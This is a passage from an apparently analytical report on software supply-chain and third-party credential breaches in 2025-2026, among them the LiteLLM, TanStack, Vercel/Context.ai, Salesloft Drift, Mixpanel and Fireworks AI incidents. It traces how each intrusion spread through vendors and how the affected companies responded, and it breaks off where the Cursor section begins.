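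The attackers probably reached LiteLLM through Trivy, but this is not fully established. Dholakia and Jaff call that route their present understanding, and BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes the exact machine, session and channel as unconfirmed. The timing fits, since the attack on LiteLLM came five days after the one on Trivy. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) places both attacks in one campaign. Between the two, the campaign also reached packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, as well as Checkmarx's scanner KICS. Scanners are useful to intruders because they run in many pipelines and need broad read access.

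On 24 March the intruders uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI without using the project's pipeline. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a customer who had read every line of it would have found nothing wrong. This is the main lesson of *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog.

### How long the versions were available, and who installed them

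Published figures conflict on how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the start at 10:39 UTC and the duration at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI is more likely to be right, because it runs the registry and imposed the quarantine. According to PyPI, the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload, so LiteLLM's figure would mean that PyPI blocked the versions before anyone complained. However, PyPI gives durations without clock times, and neither organisation has explained the difference. LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed before 16:00 UTC, which is the safer cutoff.

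The download figures also differ mainly because they cover different periods. The most widely repeated figure, 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes, comes from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, which used PyPI's public download data. PyPI's own count is more than 119,000 over a longer period. The rates are closer, at about 1,000 downloads a minute in FutureSearch's count and 780 in PyPI's. LiteLLM normally gets roughly 1,700 installs a minute, from which PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs fetch whatever version is newest.

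The number of affected organisations is probably far below the 119,000 downloads, because automated systems may install the same package dozens of times a day. Many of these organisations may never have chosen LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. A programmer who installed a framework for AI agents that morning could have received LiteLLM as one of its components.

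The malware collected environment variables, database passwords, server login keys and credentials for the major cloud platforms. FutureSearch reports that it also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. The malware targeted much more than access to models, and for many victims the cloud credentials were probably the most serious loss.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with everything it needs to run, were not affected, because the image pins its components to fixed versions. LiteLLM's own cloud service was not affected either. According to the Mozilla.ai post, the attacker "got the keys to everything", which fairly describes what an affected machine could lose. However, some of the gateway servers with the largest collections of keys must have been running the official image, so the malware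 probably reached more programmers' laptops and build machines than shared gateways.

### TeamPCP and the sale of credentials

The malware in the Trivy attack contained a label naming its makers as TeamPCP. The label is weak evidence because anyone could have written it. Aqua Security says it could be a false trail but finds the attribution plausible because the tools and targets resemble those in the group's earlier attacks, some of which were on badly configured cloud systems. Vanderlee and Carrera attribute a series of package attacks between February and May 2026 to TeamPCP.

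TeamPCP makes money from stolen credentials by selling them or by working with extortion gangs, according to Vanderlee and Carrera. Akamai (2026), an internet infrastructure company, reports that the ransomware group Vect announced a partnership with TeamPCP. Someone other than the thief may therefore use a stolen credential, possibly weeks later, so seeing no misuse in the first few days is little evidence that the victim is safe.

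Google's investigators saw TeamPCP try to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks. Vanderlee and Carrera do not name the victims or say how often this worked, so it is unclear how many organisations lost more than credentials. The intruders used some of the stolen credentials to compromise further packages. On 27 March they published malicious versions of a package from Telnyx, a communications company. PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine them, longer than for LiteLLM, even though this time the quarantine was automatic.

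### TanStack's own pipeline

TanStack's packages are free JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026 intruders published two malicious versions of each of 42 packages, 84 in total, in six minutes. They gained the release pipeline's authority to publish rather than stealing a publishing password, because TanStack's release process did not depend on one. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the project's own account of how they did it.

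Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and the project's automated systems often test the proposal before a person has looked at it. One of TanStack's tests ran the proposer's code to measure how the change would affect the size of its packages. The test's author had seen the danger of this and limited the test's permissions. The limits did not cover the cache, where automated jobs share downloaded components to avoid fetching them every time. On the morning of 11 May, a stranger's proposal left altered files in the cache. The stranger then removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, so a maintainer who looked at it afterward would have seen no changes.

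Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix from someone else. That started the release job, which loaded its components from the cache and ran the altered files.

TanStack used trusted publishing, which PyPI had recommended to LiteLLM and other projects after the March attack. Under this system, a project has no permanent publishing password. When a release job runs, the build platform issues it a short-lived token that identifies the project and the job, and the registry checks these against what the project has registered. A token stolen from an old log is useless because it has expired. But the altered files were running inside the real release job, where they took the token and used it immediately. The job's tests had failed, so TanStack's publishing step never ran. npm still accepted the malicious packages because the token correctly identified TanStack's release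 job.

The maintainers note that nobody reviews each release under this arrangement, so any code that runs in the job can publish. PyPI advises projects to require human approval before each release. That might have helped here if the token had been available only after approval, because a reviewer would have seen the failed tests. It would help less against an intruder whose code passed the tests.

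Outside researchers noticed the malicious versions within about half an hour. TanStack had no alarm on its own releases, and its maintainers think they were lucky, because malware that did not break the tests could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. They could not delete most of the packages because npm does not allow deletion when other packages depend on them, a rule meant to stop one maintainer from breaking other people's software. TanStack could only mark the versions as deprecated, which warns users, and wait for npm to remove the files.

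The malware stole credentials from any machine that installed an affected version. If the victim maintained npm packages, the malware also tried to publish infected versions of them. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports more than 170 compromised packages that day on npm and PyPI. One was the Python package of Mistral AI, a French model developer. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, but it was not affected this time because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without loading that package.

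SecurityWeek attributes the attack to TeamPCP. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports only that Socket, a security company, suspects the group. Socket dates the start of the campaign to 29 April. The attackers called it Mini Shai-Hulud.

heise online's *After cyberattacks* (2026) reports that TanStack later admitted it had been too careless and considered limiting who may submit proposals. Such a limit would keep out some intruders, but it would also turn away some volunteers, including people like the one whose harmless fix happened to start the release job.

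### What a signature proves

A signature on a package proves that the file has not changed since someone signed it and that the signer had the right key. Some registries also offer a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which pipeline built the package and from which source code. Neither proves that the maintainers wrote everything in the package or that it is safe to run. A pipeline will sign whatever it has built, including malicious code, as happened at SolarWinds.

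According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the TanStack malware was distributed "under a trusted identity". ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* includes a report that the malware could produce valid attestations at level 3 of SLSA, a public scheme that grades how well a project protects and documents its builds. If this is right, a customer who checked the attestation would have found it valid.

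Checking attestations is still useful against an intruder who bypasses the pipeline, as happened to LiteLLM in March, because a package without its usual attestation should arouse suspicion. But LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack, so in March users had no reason to expect an attestation. The company also began to separate testing, scanning and publishing, and to sign its Docker images.

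These changes did not prevent a second attack. LiteLLM reports that on 21 October 2026 its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling the victim's machine remotely. According to the company's first account, parts of which it later corrected, the intruders had to overcome several independent controls. The malicious version also reached the container registries that distribute the Docker images, so a customer who had moved to the official image because it was safe in March could have installed malware with a valid signature in October. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

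| Attack | How the intruders published the package | Would checking its origin have raised an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Directly to PyPI, with a stolen long-lived credential | Only if LiteLLM had already been attesting its releases |
| TanStack, May 2026 | From inside the genuine release job, with its short-lived token | Probably not, because the job was genuine |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Through the genuine pipeline, which also signed it | No |

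Waiting to install new versions would have been more effective. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version younger than, say, three days. LiteLLM's malicious versions were available for hours in March, and the company withdrew the October version the day it appeared. Outsiders publicly identified the TanStack versions within half an hour. A three-day cooldown would therefore have protected users from all three. In July 2026, Dependabot, a widely used tool that proposes updates to programmers, made a three-day cooldown its default.

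A cooldown also delays repairs to dangerous flaws, so PyPI advises users to let security fixes through. If everyone used cooldowns, they might stop working because nobody would be left to notice the malware. This is a real concern for PyPI, which received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users, but it is less serious where researchers examine new packages as they appear, as they did with TanStack.

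Registries have added protections, but some would not have prevented these attacks. Since July, PyPI has refused to add files to any release more than 14 days old. Vanderlee and Carrera present this rule as an answer to the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks, but in both cases the intruders published new releases, which the rule allows.

### What the malware reached at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days after the attack, reports that the malware affected two employees' computers. The intruders then entered some of the internal source code repositories these employees could access and copied what OpenAI calls limited credential material. The company found no evidence that the intruders had reached customer data or production systems, taken other code or altered any published software, or that anyone had used the stolen credentials.

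This is OpenAI's own assessment, though it hired an outside forensics firm. Customers have little other evidence. In *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, Sharma uses the case to ask what records a European company should keep when its AI supplier has a breach.

The affected repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Someone with those certificates could sign a malicious program as OpenAI, and many computers would treat it as genuine. OpenAI found no malware signed in its name, but it replaced the certificates and asked Mac users to update their apps by 12 June.

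OpenAI did not cancel the old Mac certificate at once, because that could have stopped people from installing genuine apps or opening them for the first time. Instead, it arranged for new notarisations under that certificate to stop. Notarisation is Apple's check of Mac apps before release, and macOS by default blocks apps that have not passed it. A forged app with a valid signature would therefore have failed to open unless the user overrode the warning. Keeping the certificates out of the repositories would have been safer. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend storing signing keys in a hardware device or a vault.

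Several things could explain why the intruders got no further. The two employees had access to only some of the repositories. OpenAI isolated their computers, ended their sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. The malware was built to collect credentials automatically, but a person then had to decide what to do with them, which gave OpenAI some time. It is unclear from OpenAI's statement how much each factor contributed.

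In March, a North Korean group had published malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million downloads a week. OpenAI then began to introduce controls against this kind of attack, including a minimum age for new packages. The two computers had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have blocked the download.

### Stolen credentials outlive the package

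Removing a malicious package protects people who have not yet installed it, but any credentials it has already stolen still work. LiteLLM therefore told anyone who had installed the March versions to treat every credential on the machine as stolen.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also a victim of the TanStack attack and fared worse than OpenAI. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) records that the malware first ran on the company's build machines at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, about a minute after the first malicious packages appeared on npm. That was too soon for any researcher to have raised the alarm. The company replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken, but it missed one.

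On 14 May an intruder used that credential to act as one of Grafana's automated accounts and began copying repositories. By the next evening the intruder had copied them all and published a ransom demand. Grafana's security team learned of the demand on the morning of 16 May. The company refused to pay, and over the next day and a half it replaced or suspended every other credential the intruder might have reached.

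Grafana says its code was copied and not altered, but its own timeline includes malicious changes that it later reversed. Both can be true if the changes never reached the software it ships. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public repositories or production code. The intruder also did not get into customers' production systems.

OpenAI and Grafana had installed packages from the same campaign, but the results differed, probably in part because the malware ran on different kinds of machines. An employee's laptop usually gives access to what that employee works on, while a build machine may hold credentials for automated accounts that work across the whole company. At Grafana, one such account was enough to copy everything.

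Aqua Security had made the same kind of mistake on 1 March, when it replaced most of Trivy's credentials but left the intruders enough to publish their malicious version 18 days later. The mistake is easy to make because an intruder needs only one credential that the company has forgotten. Grafana had to examine 280 applications connected to its GitHub account and 1,200 repositories before it was satisfied. Credentials that expire within minutes make an incomplete search less dangerous. Grafana stopped all but critical code changes on 18 May and resumed normal work on each repository only after switching it to such credentials.

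## Delegated account access: Context.ai and Vercel, 2026

The credential that Grafana missed belonged to one of its own automated accounts. Credentials that employees create by connecting an outside application to a work account can be even harder for a company to find, because the employees may never tell anyone about the connection. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts other companies' websites and web applications, disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems through such a connection. One employee had signed up for an AI tool made by Context.ai.

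### How an application gets access and keeps it

These connections generally use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an outside application access to an account through a token. Suppose an employee wants an AI tool to turn the files in her Google account into a presentation. The tool sends her browser to Google, where she logs in with her password and a code from her phone. Google then lists the permissions the tool requests, such as reading her files or sending mail in her name. If she agrees, Google gives the tool a token that covers those permissions, which developers call scopes.

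The tool usually gets two tokens. Winser and Chun (2016), in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*, distinguish short-lived access tokens from long-lived refresh tokens. The tool presents the access token with each request and uses the refresh token to get a new one when it expires, so it can still read the user's files months later without the user present. A stolen refresh token is of limited use alone because the tool normally has to present its own key with it, but a vendor's servers hold both the token and the key.

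A stolen token bypasses the second factor because the employee already passed that check when she connected the tool, and Google does not repeat it for each request. Changing the password may not disable the token, which doesn't contain the password. If every password change cancelled every token, users would have to reconnect all their applications each time. Google therefore revokes only some tokens when a password changes, mainly those that give access to mail, as Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains. A token that covers only files or a calendar can keep working. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), which summarises Google's rules for developers, adds that a refresh token stops working after six months without use, but a thief can prevent this by using it regularly. The reliable remedy is to revoke the token itself, which requires knowing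 that it exists.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Context.ai's main product is AI software that companies run on their own systems. In June 2025 it also released AI Office Suite, a product anyone could sign up for that used AI agents to build documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Users could let the agents act in their other applications through a service run by another company, which Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) does not name.

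In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its environment at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. It hired CrowdStrike to investigate, told the one customer it had identified as affected, closed the environment and discontinued the suite. In April it learned, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also copied some users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down Context.ai's own servers would not by itself have cancelled any copied tokens, because Google decides whether to accept a token for a Google account.

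Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. According to Context.ai, at least one Vercel employee had signed up for its suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have allowed. Context.ai has an interest in drawing attention to Vercel's settings, and Vercel's bulletin mentions neither the settings nor the permissions. Both companies agree that the attack began at Context.ai and reached Vercel through an employee who used Context.ai's tool.

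Vercel (2026) closed the incident on 16 October, and the final version of its bulletin describes the rest of the intruder's route. The intruder took over the employee's account in Google Workspace, Google's mail and document service for organisations, and used it to reach the employee's Vercel account. From there the intruder entered one of Vercel's environments and moved through its systems, listing and decrypting environment variables that customers had stored.

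The bulletin does not explain how a token for an office tool gave the attacker full control of a Google account, or how the attacker used that account to get into the Vercel account. Access to the employee's email would be enough for the second step if the Vercel account accepted emailed login links, but this is a guess.

Vercel's customers can mark an environment variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value back later. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, told customers that the company encrypts all variables at rest, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*. But its systems could decrypt the ones not marked sensitive, and the intruder used that ability. TechRadar's *'We've identified a security incident'* says that Vercel lost "non-sensitive" customer data. That term refers to the setting the customer chose, so the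 data could still include the password to a customer's database. Vercel told customers to treat any keys, tokens and database credentials in unmarked variables as potentially exposed, and warned that stolen credentials could still work after customers deleted their Vercel projects or accounts.

The number of affected customers is still unknown. Vercel first said that the breach affected a limited subset of customers. It then searched more of its logs, including records of who had read environment variables, and found a few more accounts that the intruder had compromised. The search also found some customer accounts with signs of a different compromise, which Vercel thinks began outside its systems.

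### What the intruder did not reach

Variables marked sensitive apparently stayed unreadable. In April Vercel said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed them, according to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms security incident after attackers claim access to internal systems*. The final bulletin does not repeat that statement, but it lists only unmarked variables as decrypted and still recommends the sensitive setting. The protection is limited because a customer's program must receive the real value to use it, so an intruder who could run altered code in the customer's project might read the value there. Vercel advised customers to look for deployments (new versions put into service) that they did not recognise.

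Vercel also publishes widely used open-source software, including Next.js, a framework for building websites. An intruder able to publish an altered version of Next.js would have reached far more companies than Vercel hosts. By 20 April, Vercel's security team had checked its npm packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and found that none had been altered. This is better evidence than a company's statement about its own systems, because outsiders took part and the packages are public. It is unclear whether the intruder tried to reach the publishing process.

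### Claims that neither company has confirmed

The day before Vercel's announcement, somebody on a criminal forum offered to sell Vercel's access keys, source code and a database. The seller posted a file of 580 employee records, according to TechRadar, and wanted $2 million. Help Net Security reports that the seller boasted the stolen information could be used for "the largest supply chain attack ever." The seller claimed to belong to ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion group, but the group denied any involvement, and the post later disappeared. Vercel's bulletin does not confirm the theft of source code or a database. The employee file suggests the seller had something from inside the company, but a list of names and email addresses is much less valuable than what the seller advertised.

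The security company Trend Micro traces the attack to an earlier start, in about February 2026, when Lumma Stealer, a program that collects saved passwords and login sessions, infected a machine at Context.ai. A previous version of its analysis, published in April, dated the start to around June 2024, a year before AI Office Suite existed. The February date fits Context.ai's account better, but Context.ai did not explain in its statement how the intruder got in.

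Vercel published the identifier of the malicious connection without naming the vendor. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security linked the identifier to Context.ai through a browser extension that had disappeared from Google's store on 27 March. Context.ai then confirmed the breach.

Rauch said he strongly suspected that AI had "significantly accelerated" the attack, because the intruder moved quickly and knew Vercel's systems well. The bulletin cites the same two observations as signs of a highly sophisticated attacker and does not mention AI. Both are weak evidence of AI use, since ordinary scripts are also fast and Vercel documents much of its product publicly.

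Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the incident a double supply-chain attack, first on Context.ai's users and then on Vercel's customers. That fairly describes whose credentials the intruder could read. The bulletin does not specify whether anyone used a customer's exposed credentials to enter that customer's other systems.

### Salesloft Drift: tokens for hundreds of companies

An employee had granted the access at Vercel, though the company had not chosen the vendor. In the Drift breach of August 2025, which exposed Cloudflare's support cases, the affected companies had bought the chatbot and connected it to Salesforce themselves, so an inventory of approved vendors would have included it.

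Mandiant traced the intrusion for Salesloft, which published the findings in its *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user. In September, investigators still did not know how the intruder had got into that account (The Hacker News, 2025). The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. With those tokens, the intruder did not need to deceive any of the customers' employees.

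Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. The figures are compatible because the first counts possible victims and many companies do not announce a breach.

The intruder apparently wanted credentials more than customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from Google's security teams, reports that the intruder searched the copied data for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

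Cloudflare used the Drift chatbot to let visitors to its website get in touch. That task should not require permission to export every support case, but the chatbot's token allowed it. The intruder used the token to list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account, count its contacts and users, and check how much data a program could request. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from the remaining logs.

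The damage was smaller where the permissions were narrower. On 9 August the intruder used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues stress that these tokens could open only accounts whose owners had connected them to the feature, not others at the same company. Elastic, a software company, found that one mailbox had been exposed this way but that its Salesforce data was untouched. The Vercel intruder also started with one employee's account, but reached internal systems through it.

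Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, three days before Cloudflare heard of the breach. Salesloft later replaced the keys Drift used to identify itself to other services, which disabled all the affected OAuth tokens at once. It could not disable the ordinary API keys that some customers had issued to Drift, so those customers had to cancel the keys themselves.

Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's main sales product and confirmed that the product's systems were separate from Drift's. This separation protected the product's customers from a similar theft, though Salesforce temporarily disconnected the product as a precaution.

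The same method worked again the next year at Klue, whose software helps companies track their competitors. On 11 June 2026 an intruder used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that connected Klue to its customers' applications. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* reports that this code collected credentials, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

### Mixpanel: a vendor that only received data

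Mixpanel is an analytics company that tells website owners how people use their sites. OpenAI used Mixpanel on the website where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages on 8 November 2025, and an intruder exported a set of customer data. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

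According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data could include users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. It contained no prompts, model responses, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI first said the victims were users of its API, which programs use to call its models. In December it added that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had logged in to the developer site or written to its help centre.

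The breach went no further because Mixpanel, as far as either company reports, held no credential that gave access to OpenAI's systems. The intruder could take only what OpenAI's website had already sent to Mixpanel. A list of OpenAI's API users is still useful for writing convincing fraudulent emails, and OpenAI warned its users to expect some. It also stopped using Mixpanel.

An analytics vendor whose code runs on the customer's pages can be more dangerous than this, because an intruder who changed the code might read what visitors type there. Neither Mixpanel nor OpenAI reports that this happened. The Record notes that Mixpanel released few details about the attack, so most of the public information about how it affected OpenAI comes from OpenAI.

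### The permission and the loss

The extent of each breach depended largely on what the vendor was allowed to do.

| Vendor | What it was allowed to do | What the intruder reached |
|---|---|---|
| Context.ai | Act in one Vercel employee's Google account, with "Allow All" permissions by Context.ai's account | That account, Vercel's internal systems and customers' variables not marked sensitive |
| Salesloft Drift | Read and update customers' Salesforce records; for some users, read mail | Salesforce data at many companies and a few mailboxes |
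| Mixpanel | Receive data about visitors to OpenAI's developer site | Names, email addresses and other account details |

A permission can also give an intruder more than its wording suggests. Drift's token gave no access to Cloudflare's network, but it could read support cases into which customers had pasted working keys. Similarly, a Vercel security team reviewing the Context.ai connection might have seen a risk to one employee's documents and mail, and would have had to ask separately what else that employee's Google account could open. Administrators can require approval before staff connect an outside application, but whoever approves it has to answer that question too.

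## An inference provider and its customers: Fireworks AI, Uber, Notion and Cursor, 2026

Cursor gave Fireworks AI a much narrower permission than Cloudflare had given the Drift chatbot, but an intruder who obtained Fireworks' key still replaced a program that Cursor delivered to its users. Two other customers, Uber and Notion, lost data they had let Fireworks process.

Fireworks specialises in openly available models. Greig reports that it has more than 10,000 customers, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, gives its July valuation as $17.5 billion. It was a very different supplier from the refrigeration contractor through which intruders entered Target.

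The four companies published separate accounts of the incident. The timeline below combines David's comparison of their notices with the dates in Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) and Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds that somebody is misusing its internal credentials and starts containment |
| 7 October | An intruder uses Fireworks' credentials to read Uber's data |
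| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin and informs Uber, which cuts its data connections |
| 23 October | A cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research and development machines has a security incident |
| 24 October | An intruder enters those machines through the provider |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves a tampered extension for about 11 hours |
| 1 November | Cursor sees the last malicious activity |
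| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders reached a small set of its data |
| 3 and 4 November | Notion disconnects from Fireworks, then deletes its data there |
| 6 to 8 November | Fireworks warns Notion that customer data may be involved, then confirms which data |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes its second bulletin, and Notion contacts affected customers |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with state attorneys general |
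| 13 November | Cursor publishes its report |

### Two events at Fireworks

In the first event, the intruder used Fireworks' internal credentials to read environment variables from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An evaluation job measures how well a model does a task. For example, a law firm might put 500 questions to its tuned model and have another company's model grade the answers. The job needs a key to that company's service, so the firm stores one with Fireworks, and LLMjacking groups sell keys of this kind.

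Fireworks began containing the breach on 6 October, but the intruder read Uber's data on 7 October. At least one credential therefore still worked a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse.

The second event began at one of Fireworks' own suppliers, a cloud host. On 24 October an intruder used the host's compromised systems to reach the research and development machines that Fireworks kept there. Greig quotes Fireworks as saying that the intruder ran an unauthorised workload, or computing job, on those machines, which "led to additional customer data impact". It is unclear whether the customer data was on the machines or whether the intruder found credentials there that gave access to storage elsewhere.

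Fireworks detected the second intrusion the same day. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the November bulletin, reports that Fireworks saw no successful access to its customer-facing systems after 25 October. UNN reports that Bloomberg's sources spoke of tens of thousands of files. That number is hard to interpret because a dataset can be one large file or thousands of small ones.

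The theft of Uber's data belongs to the first event, because the intruder read the data more than two weeks before 23 October. Some press reports treat the two events as one. Inc. Russia, for instance, dates the start of the incident to 23 October and lists Uber among its victims.

### From no evidence to incomplete weights

In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the requests customers send to a model and the answers it returns). A month later, it reported that the intruder had reached datasets, incomplete model weights and secrets in a limited set of accounts. It also found that the intruder had seen account and billing information, such as invoices, payment history and balances. Card numbers were not exposed because Fireworks does not store them.

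TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes Fireworks' explanation that it knew only that the intruder had reached stored secrets when it published the first bulletin, and that it discovered the rest later.

The first bulletin may well have been accurate. Fireworks published it three days into the investigation, and some of the losses may have happened two weeks later, on 24 October. In its explanation, the company does not say which event the loss of the datasets and weights belongs to. However, a customer would have been wrong to treat "no evidence" on 9 October as a finding that its datasets were safe. Investigators usually look first at the systems where they noticed the intruder, and they need longer to establish what else the intruder could have opened.

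The phrase "incomplete model weights" could mean two things. A large model's weights usually fill several files, and the thief may have copied only some of them, in which case the model probably won't run. The phrase could also mean the weights of a model that had not finished training. Such a model normally runs, perhaps a little less well than the final version, so the thief would have most of what the customer paid for. 杨 and UNN both read the phrase the second way, but the English wording fits either.

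Fireworks also found no evidence that anyone had taken inference traffic. By default, its inference service does not keep customers' requests or the model's answers, a policy called zero data retention. Yet Notion lost chat transcripts, which consist of requests and answers. These transcripts probably came from a dataset stored at Fireworks rather than from live traffic, because Notion used Fireworks to sort past conversations into categories. Zero data retention can't protect files that a customer has uploaded for the provider to keep and work on.

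According to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*, Fireworks replaced credentials and service accounts, removed unnecessary elevated privileges and made it harder to create new credentials without authorisation. The last measure guards against intruders adding their own credentials, as they did in the SolarWinds case. Fireworks does not appear to have said whether this happened in its own breach.

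Fireworks also moved some training jobs to an isolated environment and, for certain services, temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading datasets themselves. These measures disrupted some of the work of customers who had lost nothing.

### Uber: valid credentials and silent alerts

Uber kept the data in a cloud storage environment that it had built for Fireworks' work. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* quotes the notice that Uber's lawyer filed in Iowa, according to which Uber's own cloud security team supervised the environment. UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers* describes it as Uber's environment at Fireworks. The filing is the better source, and its account means that the alerts that failed were Uber's.

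The intruder took images of driving licences and text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. The extracted text suggests that Uber was using Fireworks' models to read the licences.

Uber had switched on alerts for the environment, but none went off. According to the filing, the intruder used valid credentials and "data flows enabled by the compromise on the service provider's system", so the requests seem to have come through Fireworks' own systems. If so, restricting the vendor's key to the vendor's network, a common precaution that David recommends, might not have helped. It stops a thief from using the key anywhere else, but these requests would have come from an approved address and account, for files that Fireworks read in the course of its work. An alert on the number of files read might have worked if the intruder read many more of them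 than Fireworks' ordinary jobs did.

The separate environment limited the damage. According to the filing, the stolen credentials did not work on Uber's other systems, so the intruder could not move from the licences to trip records or payments. But the environment contained a lot of personal data. If Fireworks had already processed some of the licences, Uber could have reduced the loss by deleting those images once they were processed.

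The reported number of victims rose quickly. Whittaker's *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* reported notices covering 7,870 people: 2,567 in Massachusetts, 3,430 in South Carolina and 1,873 in Rhode Island. ITPro counted at least 16,236 after more states published figures. Uber then stated in an Oregon filing that it had notified 149,346 people in total. The earlier numbers were partial counts from individual states, so the increase does not mean that the theft had continued.

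Uber found on 13 October that the intruder had seen personal information, according to da Costa's *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor*, which cites Reuters. When it filed the state notices four weeks later, it had not identified any misuse of the data. But drivers cannot change their dates of birth, and the images could be useful to fraudsters for years.

### Notion: workspaces and unlabelled transcripts

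Notion makes software for notes, documents and shared projects, with a built-in AI assistant. It used Fireworks to run open-weight models for the product and to classify conversations for a feature called Insights, which shows customers how they use the assistant. The intruders obtained the transcripts for Insights.

Notion learned this in stages. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told it that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which Notion found was synthetic data it had created for testing. Notion still disconnected its systems by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks. This prevented further losses but could not retrieve the copies the intruders already had. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have accessed customer data, and two days later it confirmed the final dataset. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of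 User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* dates the deletion to 3 November, but Notion's updated advisory gives the 4th.

The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas in which a person, team or company keeps its documents. Notion's advisory gives this figure, as does Arghire (2026) in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats*, relaying TechCrunch, instead reports "approximately 1% of its users". The share of workspaces cannot be converted into a share of users, because one workspace may belong to a student and another to a company with thousands of staff.

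For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. They also left out the results of tool calls, such as the contents of a document the assistant had looked up. Notion could still work out whom to contact, presumably by comparing the text with its own records, which an intruder would not have.

The transcripts are less useful to a thief without the labels, but they aren't anonymous. If an employee asked the assistant to improve a letter about a colleague's dismissal, the letter may name both people and the company. Passwords and keys that users pasted into a chat can also be useful to a thief without the labels. Many keys begin with a few characters that show which service issued them, so a thief can often use one without knowing whose it is. Notion told affected customers to treat the data as exposed and replace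 any passwords or keys in it.

The advisory does not say which of the two events exposed the transcripts. The date of Fireworks' first warning suggests it was the second, as does TechCrunch's account, in which the intruder got in through the cloud provider and a development system.

### Cursor: how read access became write access

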